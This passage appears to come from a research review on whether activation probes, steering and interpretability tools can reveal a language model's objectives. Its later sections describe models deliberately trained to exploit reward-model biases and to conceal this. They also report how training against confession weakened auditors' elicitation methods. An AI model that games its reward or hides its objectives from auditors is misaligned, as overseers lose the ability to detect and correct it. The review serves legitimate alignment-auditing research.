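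The injected "green" shows that the target is separate from the reason for choosing it. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", but the model still wrote a fluent line ending with it. When Bush and colleagues successfully edited the Sokoban agent's route, the boxes still reached their targets, whereas the edit to the poem replaced the target itself and lost the rhyme. The part of the model that writes the line seems to work with whatever target is set, at least in most cases. The endings of the other 30% of lines are worth checking. If they mostly rhymed, something in the model may be correcting targets that don't fit.

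The attribution graph doesn't explain why the model is looking for a rhyme either, only how the sound of "grab it" leads to "rabbit". Part of the answer may lie in the attention patterns that the graph holds fixed. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of a line of poetry and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the rhyme. Suppressing these features made the larger models rhyme much less often. They come closer than "rabbit" to explaining why the model rhymes, but they would be just as useful to a model with any of the three objectives.

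To separate the objectives, researchers would have to change the context so that they call for different endings.

| Context | To rhyme | To please the reader | To predict likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original request for a rhyming couplet | Rhyme | Rhyme | Rhyme |
| The reader asks for a second line that doesn't rhyme | Rhyme | No rhyme | No rhyme |
| The couplet follows many failed rhymes by the same poet, and the reader hopes for a good one | Rhyme | Rhyme | Probably no rhyme |

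If the model stopped rhyming when asked to in the second context, that would rule out an objective of always rhyming, but not one of rhyming whenever someone wants a rhyme.

The third context works best for a model trained only to predict ordinary documents. Developers usually train chat models further on responses that people like, so their most likely reply is often also the most pleasing. For these models, researchers would need cases where typical replies disappoint the reader. For example, a reader might say they are tired of clichés, while most replies to such requests still rhyme "light" with "night". A model trying to please this reader should look for a fresher rhyme, provided it can recognise a cliché.

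The model's output alone would answer much of this, but activations could also show how the model made its choice. If "rabbit" still became active at the line break when the reader had asked for no rhyme, the sound of "grab it" probably brings up the word automatically, and its presence would be weak evidence about the objective. If "rabbit" stayed inactive, the request must have affected the choice of target. Researchers could then copy activations from the words of that request into the original prompt, one group of features at a time, and look for the ones that stop the model from planning a rhyme. Those features would help determine which targets the model adopts, and testing them in the other contexts could show whether they track what the reader wants or the pattern of the text.

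## Signals of expected success and preference in language models

The "rabbit" features identify the word that Haiku is writing towards, but they don't measure how good an ending it is. Researchers have looked for value-like signals in language models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports activations that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in the activations that predicts which of two tasks a model will choose.

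### Forecasting a correct answer

Xu and colleagues treat a language model that is solving a problem as an agent whose reward is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The value of an unfinished solution is then the chance that the model will reach the correct answer if it carries on from there:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_T) \mid s_t\big] = P(\text{correct answer} \mid s_t)$$

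Here $s_t$ is the problem plus the first $t$ tokens of the solution, and $s_T$ is the finished solution. If a model completes the same half-written solution 100 times and gets the right answer 40 times, the value is 0.4. A stronger model would have a higher value at the same point.

They trained a probe with one hidden layer to estimate this value from a single layer's activations after each token. Their method, temporal difference learning, trains each estimate $\hat V$ to agree with the next one. The temporal difference error is the gap between the two:

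$$\delta_t = \gamma \hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1})$$

If the estimate is 0.4 before a token and 0.9 after it, the error is about 0.5, since the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99999. After the last token, the error is the actual reward minus the final estimate. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the squares of these errors. Only the final estimate is compared directly with the reward, which influences earlier estimates through the ones in between.

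Xu and colleagues then tested how much of the layer the probe needs. They removed the neurons, their term for the individual numbers in the layer's activations, to which the probe gave the smallest weights. With less than 1% of the neurons left, which they call value neurons, the probe predicted about as well as before. A forecast of success is a single number, so in principle a few neurons could carry it. The result doesn't show that the rest of the layer lacks the information, because another small set of neurons might work too.

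Before the model starts writing, the probe predicts success with modest accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured how often it ranks a question the model will answer correctly above one the model will get wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than the value neurons on both sets. By the end of the response, the probe's score was mostly above 0.8.

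### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems. It normally answers 75.2% of the questions correctly in MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy after zeroing.

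| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons from a next-token probe | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The next-token probe had the same design as the value probe but learned to predict the next token. Wanda, a method for shrinking networks, takes into account the sizes of both weights and activations.

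Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. It had little effect on two tests of factual recall, where accuracy went from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward.

The length of the answers could also explain this difference. Suppose the damage ruins one token in every thousand. A 5-token factual answer would be intact 99.5% of the time, but a 500-token solution only about 61% of the time. To rule this out, researchers would need to test long tasks without a correct answer, such as copying or continuing a story.

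Xu and colleagues describe the ablations as preliminary and name two unresolved problems. A probe trained on different sample solutions might select different neurons, and the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Setting a large activation to zero changes the network's state far more than zeroing a small one, so it could break the model regardless of what the neuron encodes. Xu and colleagues also say that an independent replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of these results.

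They did test four other ways of picking out unusual neurons or weights in layer 2. The most damaging lowered MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, still far above 37.0%. But the largest effect was in layer 5, where they didn't repeat these controls. A better comparison would zero many random sets of neurons with activations as large as the value neurons'.

The locations of the value neurons are also inconclusive evidence. Two models trained from the same base model each share far more value neurons with it than chance would predict. When the probe keeps 1% of the neurons, about 28% of the neurons selected in either the base model or a trained version are selected in both, compared with 0.5% for random sets. However, neurons with unusually large activations might also stay in the same places during further training.

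### Better or worse than expected

Temporal difference errors can also measure progress. Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model complete the solution several times from the end of each paragraph. They used the share of correct answers to estimate the value at that point. For example, if a mistake in one paragraph lowers the share from 0.9 to 0.2, the error for that paragraph is about −0.7.

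They trained another probe to predict these errors, and it also needed only a few neurons. They called these neurons "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. In four example solutions, the activation of one such neuron in layer 5 rises when the model finds a key step and falls when it makes a mistake.

The overall relationship is much weaker than these examples suggest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even though Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15.

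The signal was still useful for choosing between solutions. At the end of each paragraph, a search program generated four possible continuations and kept the one with the highest predicted error. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random and 67.3% for the best of the other methods. As in Leela, however, an outside program chose between the options, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model writing by itself favours continuations with a higher signal.

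Xu and colleagues also report that zeroing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers moved the peaks of a dopamine neuron, while zeroing random neurons had little effect. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of neuron work together. But zeroing only 1% of the value neurons can stop a model from solving most problems, so we would expect zeroing 20% to move the peaks even if the dopamine neuron received no value estimate from them.

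### Forecasting success without wanting it

We can't infer from the neurons that predict a correct answer whether the model is trying to be right or wrong, because the prediction is useful for either aim. A person who wants to fail an exam needs to know which answers are right, as does one who wants to pass. If $V$ is the chance of a correct answer, then $1-V$ is the chance of a wrong one, so the same neurons predict both. Replacing $V$ with $1-V$ only changes the sign of every temporal difference error.

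The researchers also chose the standard of success. They trained the probe to predict correct answers, so a reward inferred from its output would reward correct answers. Dong and colleagues' probes predicted response length in advance, but that doesn't mean the model wanted a long response.

These models quite plausibly do pursue correct answers, because reinforcement learning rewarded them for it. That argument relies on how developers trained the models, and finding the value neurons doesn't strengthen it. The base model already had many of the same neurons before this training, so their presence doesn't show that the training gave the model a new objective.

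A more informative experiment would ask the model for a convincing wrong answer to a problem it can easily solve. The signal should then be low if it forecasts correctness and high if it forecasts doing what the user asked. Researchers could also lower the signal halfway through a good solution. If the model then abandoned its approach, that would show that the signal affects its choices. Xu and colleagues suggest steering these neurons as a next step.

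*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* presents evidence for a signal that depends on the model's goals in this way. In the study, researchers trained language models in mazes made of neutral symbols and extracted vectors for rewarded and punished routes. On unrelated tasks, the punishment vector made tokens about failure and impossibility more likely, and steering with it led the models to describe themselves negatively. They conclude that the training draws on an existing estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. Even if that is right, the estimate doesn't identify the goals, but researchers could monitor it while changing one outcome at a time.

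### Turning choices into utilities

Gilg and colleagues start from what a model chooses rather than whether it succeeds. Their method comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model preferred each outcome.

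They then looked for a utility for each outcome that would explain these choices. Because models don't always answer consistently, each utility is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time. Adding the same number to every mean changes nothing, and neither does stretching the whole scale. Choices therefore determine utilities only up to a zero point and a unit.

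Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities explained more of a model's choices when the model was larger. The largest models had a less than 1% chance of preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from activations. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

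Later studies question how much can be concluded from a good fit. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome becomes more desirable. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test in only 25% to 54% of comparisons without reasoning and 58% to 74% with it. The middle size did best both with and without reasoning, so coherence didn't simply rise with scale. The test is strict, since one small dip in the likelihood of choosing an outcome across its seven versions counts as a failure.

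The wording of a question also affects which option a model chooses. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), when asked which of two names it would "put first", the model mostly chose the name that comes first alphabetically. Forced choices can therefore reflect how a model interprets the question. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than a single one.

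A model's preferences may have little influence on its other behaviour, even when they form a coherent scale. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Writing for an outcome the model had ranked highly won only 51.2% of comparisons against writing for one it had ranked low. Writing by models told to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

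Offering to fund something harmful made the models' writing worse than offering nothing, so they didn't ignore the consequences altogether. This counts against the objection that they didn't believe in the sponsor. The utilities' failure to act as incentives for better writing doesn't show that they are meaningless.

### A vector for preferred tasks

Gilg and colleagues studied preferences between tasks rather than between states of the world. They showed Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, and each model chose one to complete. The choice is therefore an action, but the same preference might not motivate the model elsewhere. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary requests, mathematics problems and requests for harmful content.

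After fitting a utility to each task, they gave the model one task at a time and recorded its activations, in Gemma's case at the token that ends the user's message. A linear probe learned to predict the utility:

$$\hat\mu = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the activations and $w$ is what they call the preference vector. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they trained the probe without any tasks on a given topic and tested it on that topic, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872.

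The probe could have achieved this by detecting what a task is about. If Gemma usually avoids harmful tasks, for example, a probe for harmful content would predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers but doesn't choose between tasks. This probe predicted the utilities less well for both models, especially on new topics. The encoder is a strong but imperfect baseline, because it may represent which tasks people consider good and may miss descriptive details that the larger models pick up.

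### The sign change under an evil persona

A better test is to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues did this with personas, characters they prompted the model to adopt. Their evil persona, Damien Kross, takes pleasure in suffering. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a response that carried out each request, and read the probe at the end of the response. The table gives the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma.

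| Probe | No persona | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Without a persona, both probes rated the harmless requests higher. Under the evil persona, only the probe on Gemma's activations rated the harmful ones higher. This is evidence that the preference vector follows what the current persona favours and doesn't just detect harm. However, the encoder's score also moved towards zero, so the wording of the conversation can explain some of the change. In Qwen, and in Gemma when the probe was read at the end of the user's message, the difference shrank but didn't change sign.

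Smaller changes to the prompt gave more consistent results. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography for the model and changed only the sentence about its interests, so that the model loved or hated a particular subject. They then ranked 50 tasks by how much each task's score rose between the two versions. The task about that subject ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

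The vector also partly carries over between personas. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the default assistant. If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, its predictions should have matched the evil persona's utilities about that badly, but their correlation was +0.243. That accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those utilities ($0.243^2 \approx 0.06$), so the assistant's probe misses most of what determines this persona's preferences.

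### Pushing a choice up or down

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it on the other's, at a strength of 6% of the average length of the activations at that layer. Gemma then chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Steering also worked under the other personas, and could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one.

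This answers one objection to the persona results, that the vector might represent obedience to the persona prompt. If it did, adding it anywhere should have pushed the evil persona towards harmful tasks. But the persona's choice followed whichever task they had promoted.

The effect may be specific to Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering Qwen at a similar strength changed the probability of a choice by at most 0.06, and much larger vectors had little more effect, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that this may be because each token passes through only some of Qwen's parts, but they don't draw a firm conclusion from such a small test.

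In Gemma, the vector is enough to change a choice, but the model can choose without it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the activations, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. They think the model probably spreads the comparison over many directions, so it can still choose when one is missing.

Steering the tasks' tokens works best between layers 17 and 26. Another experiment replaced the activations at the end of the message in layers 28 to 34 with those from a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed Gemma's choice in more than half of cases, so Gemma may rate the tasks first and store its choice a few layers later. The copied activations sometimes reversed the choice even when neither task appeared in the prompt they came from, so part of what Gemma stores is just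 a position, such as "the second task".

### What a probe trained on choices inherits

The probe learns from utilities, and the utilities come entirely from choices. Gilg and colleagues fitted it by ridge regression, which finds

$$\arg\min_{w,\,b} \sum_i (\mu_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the utility of task $i$, $x_i$ is the model's activations and $\alpha$ penalises large weights. Suppose Gemma avoids harmful tasks. It might be trying to prevent harm, to do what a helpful assistant would do, or to write responses that people rate highly. If all three objectives predict the same choices on these tasks, they predict the same utilities, and the regression gives the same vector. The correlation of 0.867 supports each of them equally.

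Testing the probe on new topics rules out some simpler explanations, such as a separate habit for each topic. It doesn't help much to distinguish the three objectives, because they would agree on most new topics too. The same probe also separates true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, though nobody trained it to. The direction responds to true statements, to cheese in a cheese-lover and to cruelty in Damien Kross, so it seems to represent something like "favoured here". This breadth makes it weaker evidence about any particular objective.

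Steering provides evidence, unavailable from choices alone, about what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. If researchers raise one task's score inside Gemma and the model then picks that task, it is more likely that the model compares scores and picks the higher one.

However, steering changes a task's score without changing the standard that produced it, just as editing channel 55 moved the cheese signal without changing how the mouse responds to cheese. The persona prompt does change the standard, so studying how is a better way to look for an objective. Researchers could keep a harmful task fixed and copy activations from a run with the persona prompt into a run without it, a few at a time, until the task's score rises.

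Researchers would also need tasks on which the proposed objectives disagree. For example, a blunt warning might prevent harm but annoy its reader. If Gemma gave that task a high score, its objective would more likely be preventing harm than pleasing raters, though a helpful assistant might also give the warning. Comparing many such tasks could narrow the list further, but so could a well-designed set of choices. The probe would be faster, and it might also show how the model rates outcomes it never gets to choose.

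### Whose preferences the vector measures

A paragraph of text can change Gemma's preferences, so it is unclear whether they belong to the model or the persona. An actor has wishes apart from the roles they play, but a language model may have no preferences apart from those of the characters it can produce. The helpful assistant is also a character, which developers have made the default through training.

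The model may have a single objective, such as continuing the text as the current character would, with the persona prompt providing information about which character to play. Or each persona may have its own objective, and the prompt selects one. Both descriptions fit the choices in the experiments. They differ in the same way as Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planner and reward, because the persona can be part of either the planner or the reward.

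A third view is that a single hidden agent plays all the personas. Gilg and colleagues tested this by applying probes trained on one persona to another and checking whose preferences the remaining errors resembled. If the default assistant were the hidden agent, the errors should have resembled its preferences. Instead, they mostly resembled those of the persona the probe was trained on. Once the researchers accounted for that, the errors matched several other personas about equally well, with the assistant second to a mathematician.

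This counts against a hidden agent with the assistant's preferences, but a linear probe trained on task choices might miss a hidden agent with other preferences. The default assistant is also still present under the other personas. When Gilg and colleagues asked the evil persona what makes a meaningful life, Gemma refused to play the role and described itself as a harmless AI assistant. With the preference vector added, it answered as Damien Kross. The same kind of steering raised the evil persona's average evilness score from 3.14 to 4.9 but left the default assistant's at about 1.

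Training can change preferences more deeply than a prompt does. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadistic character and tested a probe trained on the original assistant. The probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, while a new probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71. Probes transferred better to fine-tuned characters in a smaller Llama model, so they don't always fail after fine-tuning. But a preference vector that worked before further training may not work afterward, and a low score for harmful tasks would then not be good evidence that the model disfavors them.

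The model together with its current persona is probably the most useful unit for predicting behaviour. Gilg and colleagues also lean towards personas when they discuss welfare, since having interests seems to require broadly consistent preferences. Researchers could attribute an objective to the model itself only if they found that it pursued that objective under many personas, including those whose instructions oppose the objective. Gemma's refusal to play Damien Kross is a possible example, but a single vector removed the refusal.

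## A language model trained with a hidden objective

Nobody knows for certain what objectives Gemma and Haiku have, so we can't measure how often the methods described so far are right. Researchers can get around this by deliberately training an objective into a model and checking whether other people can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

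### Training a model to please its grader

Developers often train chat models against a reward model, a network that learns from people's judgements to score responses. If the reward model has a quirk, the chat model can exploit it to score well without being any more useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues trained Haiku with the intended objective of writing whatever the reward model would score highly, even at the user's expense. They first trained it on text that included documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences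 and to hide that it was doing so.

The other five biases tested whether the model had learned a general objective. A model whose objective is a high score should use what it has read about these biases, while one that learned only 47 separate habits should ignore them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, ran this test on a copy they built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, five from training and five held out. Training the model to prefer high-scoring responses over low-scoring ones made it exploit both groups more often. Training it only to imitate high-scoring responses generalised less well to the held-out biases.

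This is good evidence that the model has more than a collection of separate habits. However, the same documents describe all the biases, so the model might be reproducing what it read without having a high score as its objective. One way to test this would be to say in the prompt that a new reward model penalises chocolate. A model with that objective should then leave the chocolate out.

Researchers who plant an objective know what they rewarded, but they cannot be sure what the model learned. As with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, the model may have learned a different objective that earns the same reward. An audit can still be scored against the objective the researchers intended, which is more than the earlier cases offered.

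### What the auditors relied on

In the original audit, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it. The result doesn't show how much the activations helped, because the successful teams also had training data.

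Questioning the model also yielded some evidence. Its training in concealment covered what it said as the assistant, so researchers made it write the user's next message instead. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 1.2% of such messages originally revealed something about the biases, as did 11.4% of samples in which the model continued a third-person text about an assistant behaving strangely. Even the 1.2% rate is useful to an auditor who can draw many samples, since 100 independent samples would include at least one revealing message about 70% of the time ($1 - 0.988^{100} \approx 0.70$). But both methods essentially stopped working on the Llama copy after its own training in concealment.

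Researchers looked inside the model using sparse autoencoders. These produce features like those of the transcoder in the rhyme study, but they reconstruct a layer's activations instead of predicting its output.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents to measure what such tools contribute. Agents can repeat the same audit many times without remembering the answer. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures may be too high because the researchers developed the agents on the model used in these audits. They concluded that both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to success.

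Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken's agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. They worry that the first autoencoder was working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Plain search does very well on this model. In their own audits, agents that could search only the pretraining text often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

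In a report published by Anthropic, one agent attributed the model's problems to fabricated material in its training data and counted more than 630 citations of fictional research. This evidence shows where the behaviour came from, but auditors would find nothing comparable for a model whose objective arose without such documents.

The Llama copy provides some evidence that a sparse autoencoder can help even if it wasn't trained on the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an existing autoencoder and examined the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of these features was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. The same feature was active on mentions of the Oxford study in the documents, so the model seems to have linked its odd behaviours to the documents.

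But Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew what to look for. In the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical writing, so an auditor who relied on its usual label might have passed over it. The researchers didn't run a blind audit, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

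One model is a narrow basis for comparing methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are easy to notice, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

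An AI agent interviewed each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. One correct guess counted as a success. With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were behavioural and used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

- 58.0% when the agent could have the model continue raw text;
- 53.2% when it could have the model write the user's next message;
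- 51.6% when it could supply the opening words of the model's response.

Without the second model to write prompts, the same three techniques did no better than conversation. The agent often didn't use them, or used them badly.

The five tools that used the model's internals included sparse autoencoders, a logit lens and steering. Their average effect, compared with conversation alone, depended on how Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues had trained the model.

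| Behaviour planted through | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating clean answers | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitating clean answers | +0.9 points |
| Documents describing it | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

Averaged over the 14 models in each row, the internal tools made almost no difference. They worked best on models trained on documents about their own behaviour. The best behavioural tool also depended on those documents. It had the document-trained models continue raw text, which led to success in more than 80% of runs, probably because the models then produced text similar to the documents.

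Extra information can distract the agent and lower its success rate. When one tool steered the model towards honesty, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Since every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised, the scores don't measure how often a tool would lead auditors to accuse a harmless model.

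Internal tools were more promising in some individual cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Two behavioural tools did better, with 15 successful runs each. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

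*AuditBench* is a better test of finding behaviours than of finding objectives. Most of its 14 entries describe what a model does, such as inventing citations. An auditing agent can often discover such a behaviour by asking the right question, and it succeeds without explaining why the model behaves that way.

### Putting activations into words

Sparse autoencoders produce long lists of features that someone has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations directly. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study. It receives a question with some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations they want to understand at those positions:

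$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the activation taken from the other model. The formula scales $v_i$ to the same length as $h_i$. The oracles learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts and predict the words near a given activation.

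Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models trained to conceal information. One group of models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. For models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best behavioural method on two of the three kinds of secret.

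An oracle can also base its answer on the question rather than the activations. If asked whether a model is hiding a preference for chocolate, it can give a plausible reply whatever the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes confidently invented explanations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention something is also weak evidence that it is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

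A natural language autoencoder avoids the leading question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is its description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. A description therefore scores well if it holds the information needed to rebuild $h$. Nothing in the formula requires the description to be true or even readable. To make it readable, they start by training the verbalizer on summaries of texts, and they penalise it for drifting too far during later training.

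Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on Marks and colleagues' model, without giving the auditing agent any training data. Agents with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions that connected this to known biases of reward models.

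Access to internals therefore beat behavioural testing here, although it didn't in *AuditBench*, probably because success was defined differently. These agents had to find the common cause of many odd behaviours, and the model's responses show behaviours such as the chocolate but not the reason for them. The autoencoder helped the agents connect the behaviours to a single explanation, but it didn't significantly increase the number they found.

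The success rate is still low, and the autoencoder's advantage depends on what else the auditor has. It helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining text, where a plain search already did well. The autoencoder also had to be trained on the right layer. Autoencoders trained just before the middle of the model yielded references to reward models, but those trained two-thirds of the way through yielded references only to particular biases.

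A subtler problem is that the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it was also trained on the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its weights contain implicit knowledge of them, and think the autoencoder's training draws this out. When the verbalizer mentions reward model bias, the idea may come partly from this knowledge rather than the activation. The failure at the later layer suggests that the activation matters, since that layer's verbalizer was trained on the same documents. Giving the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku would be a more direct check. If it still mentioned reward models as often, its descriptions would be weak evidence about the audited model's state.

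The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes quote sentences that appear nowhere in the text, though their false claims usually fit its general theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, because they had no way to verify claims about the model's internal state.

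### Knowing what scores well and wanting to score well

To win the audit, an agent has to show that the model knows its behaviours exploit documented biases of reward models. This knowledge does not establish the model's objective. The training documents describe the biases at length, so we would expect the model to represent them even if it did not aim to exploit them.

The Llama feature is more suggestive, because it becomes active as the model exploits a bias. But the feature could represent a passage's resemblance to something in the Oxford study without having caused the model to write the passage. Suppressing such a feature and finding that chocolate no longer appears in the output would not be enough either. A model whose objective is a high score needs information about what scores well, so removing that information would stop the behaviour without changing the objective. The same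 ambiguity arose when Mini and colleagues edited the maze network's record of where the cheese was.

Changing the content of the knowledge would be more informative than removing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a toy setting with Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description of the model's state, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations made it choose odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of adding a random vector.

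If the edit worked as intended, it changed what the model believed about the reward, and the model's choice changed accordingly. We would expect this from a model seeking the reward in that setting, but not from one with a fixed habit of giving even numbers. However, a model that simply does whatever the system prompt seems to call for would also respond to the edit. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt and on sampling settings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

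Researchers could run the same experiment on the model with the planted objective by changing its internal record from "reward models like chocolate" to "reward models dislike chocolate" and asking for a recipe. If the model stopped adding chocolate, and left it out more often than an ordinary Haiku does, it would appear to be using the record to seek a high score. If it kept adding chocolate, the behavior would look more like a habit.

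### Would an unplanned objective be as easy to find?

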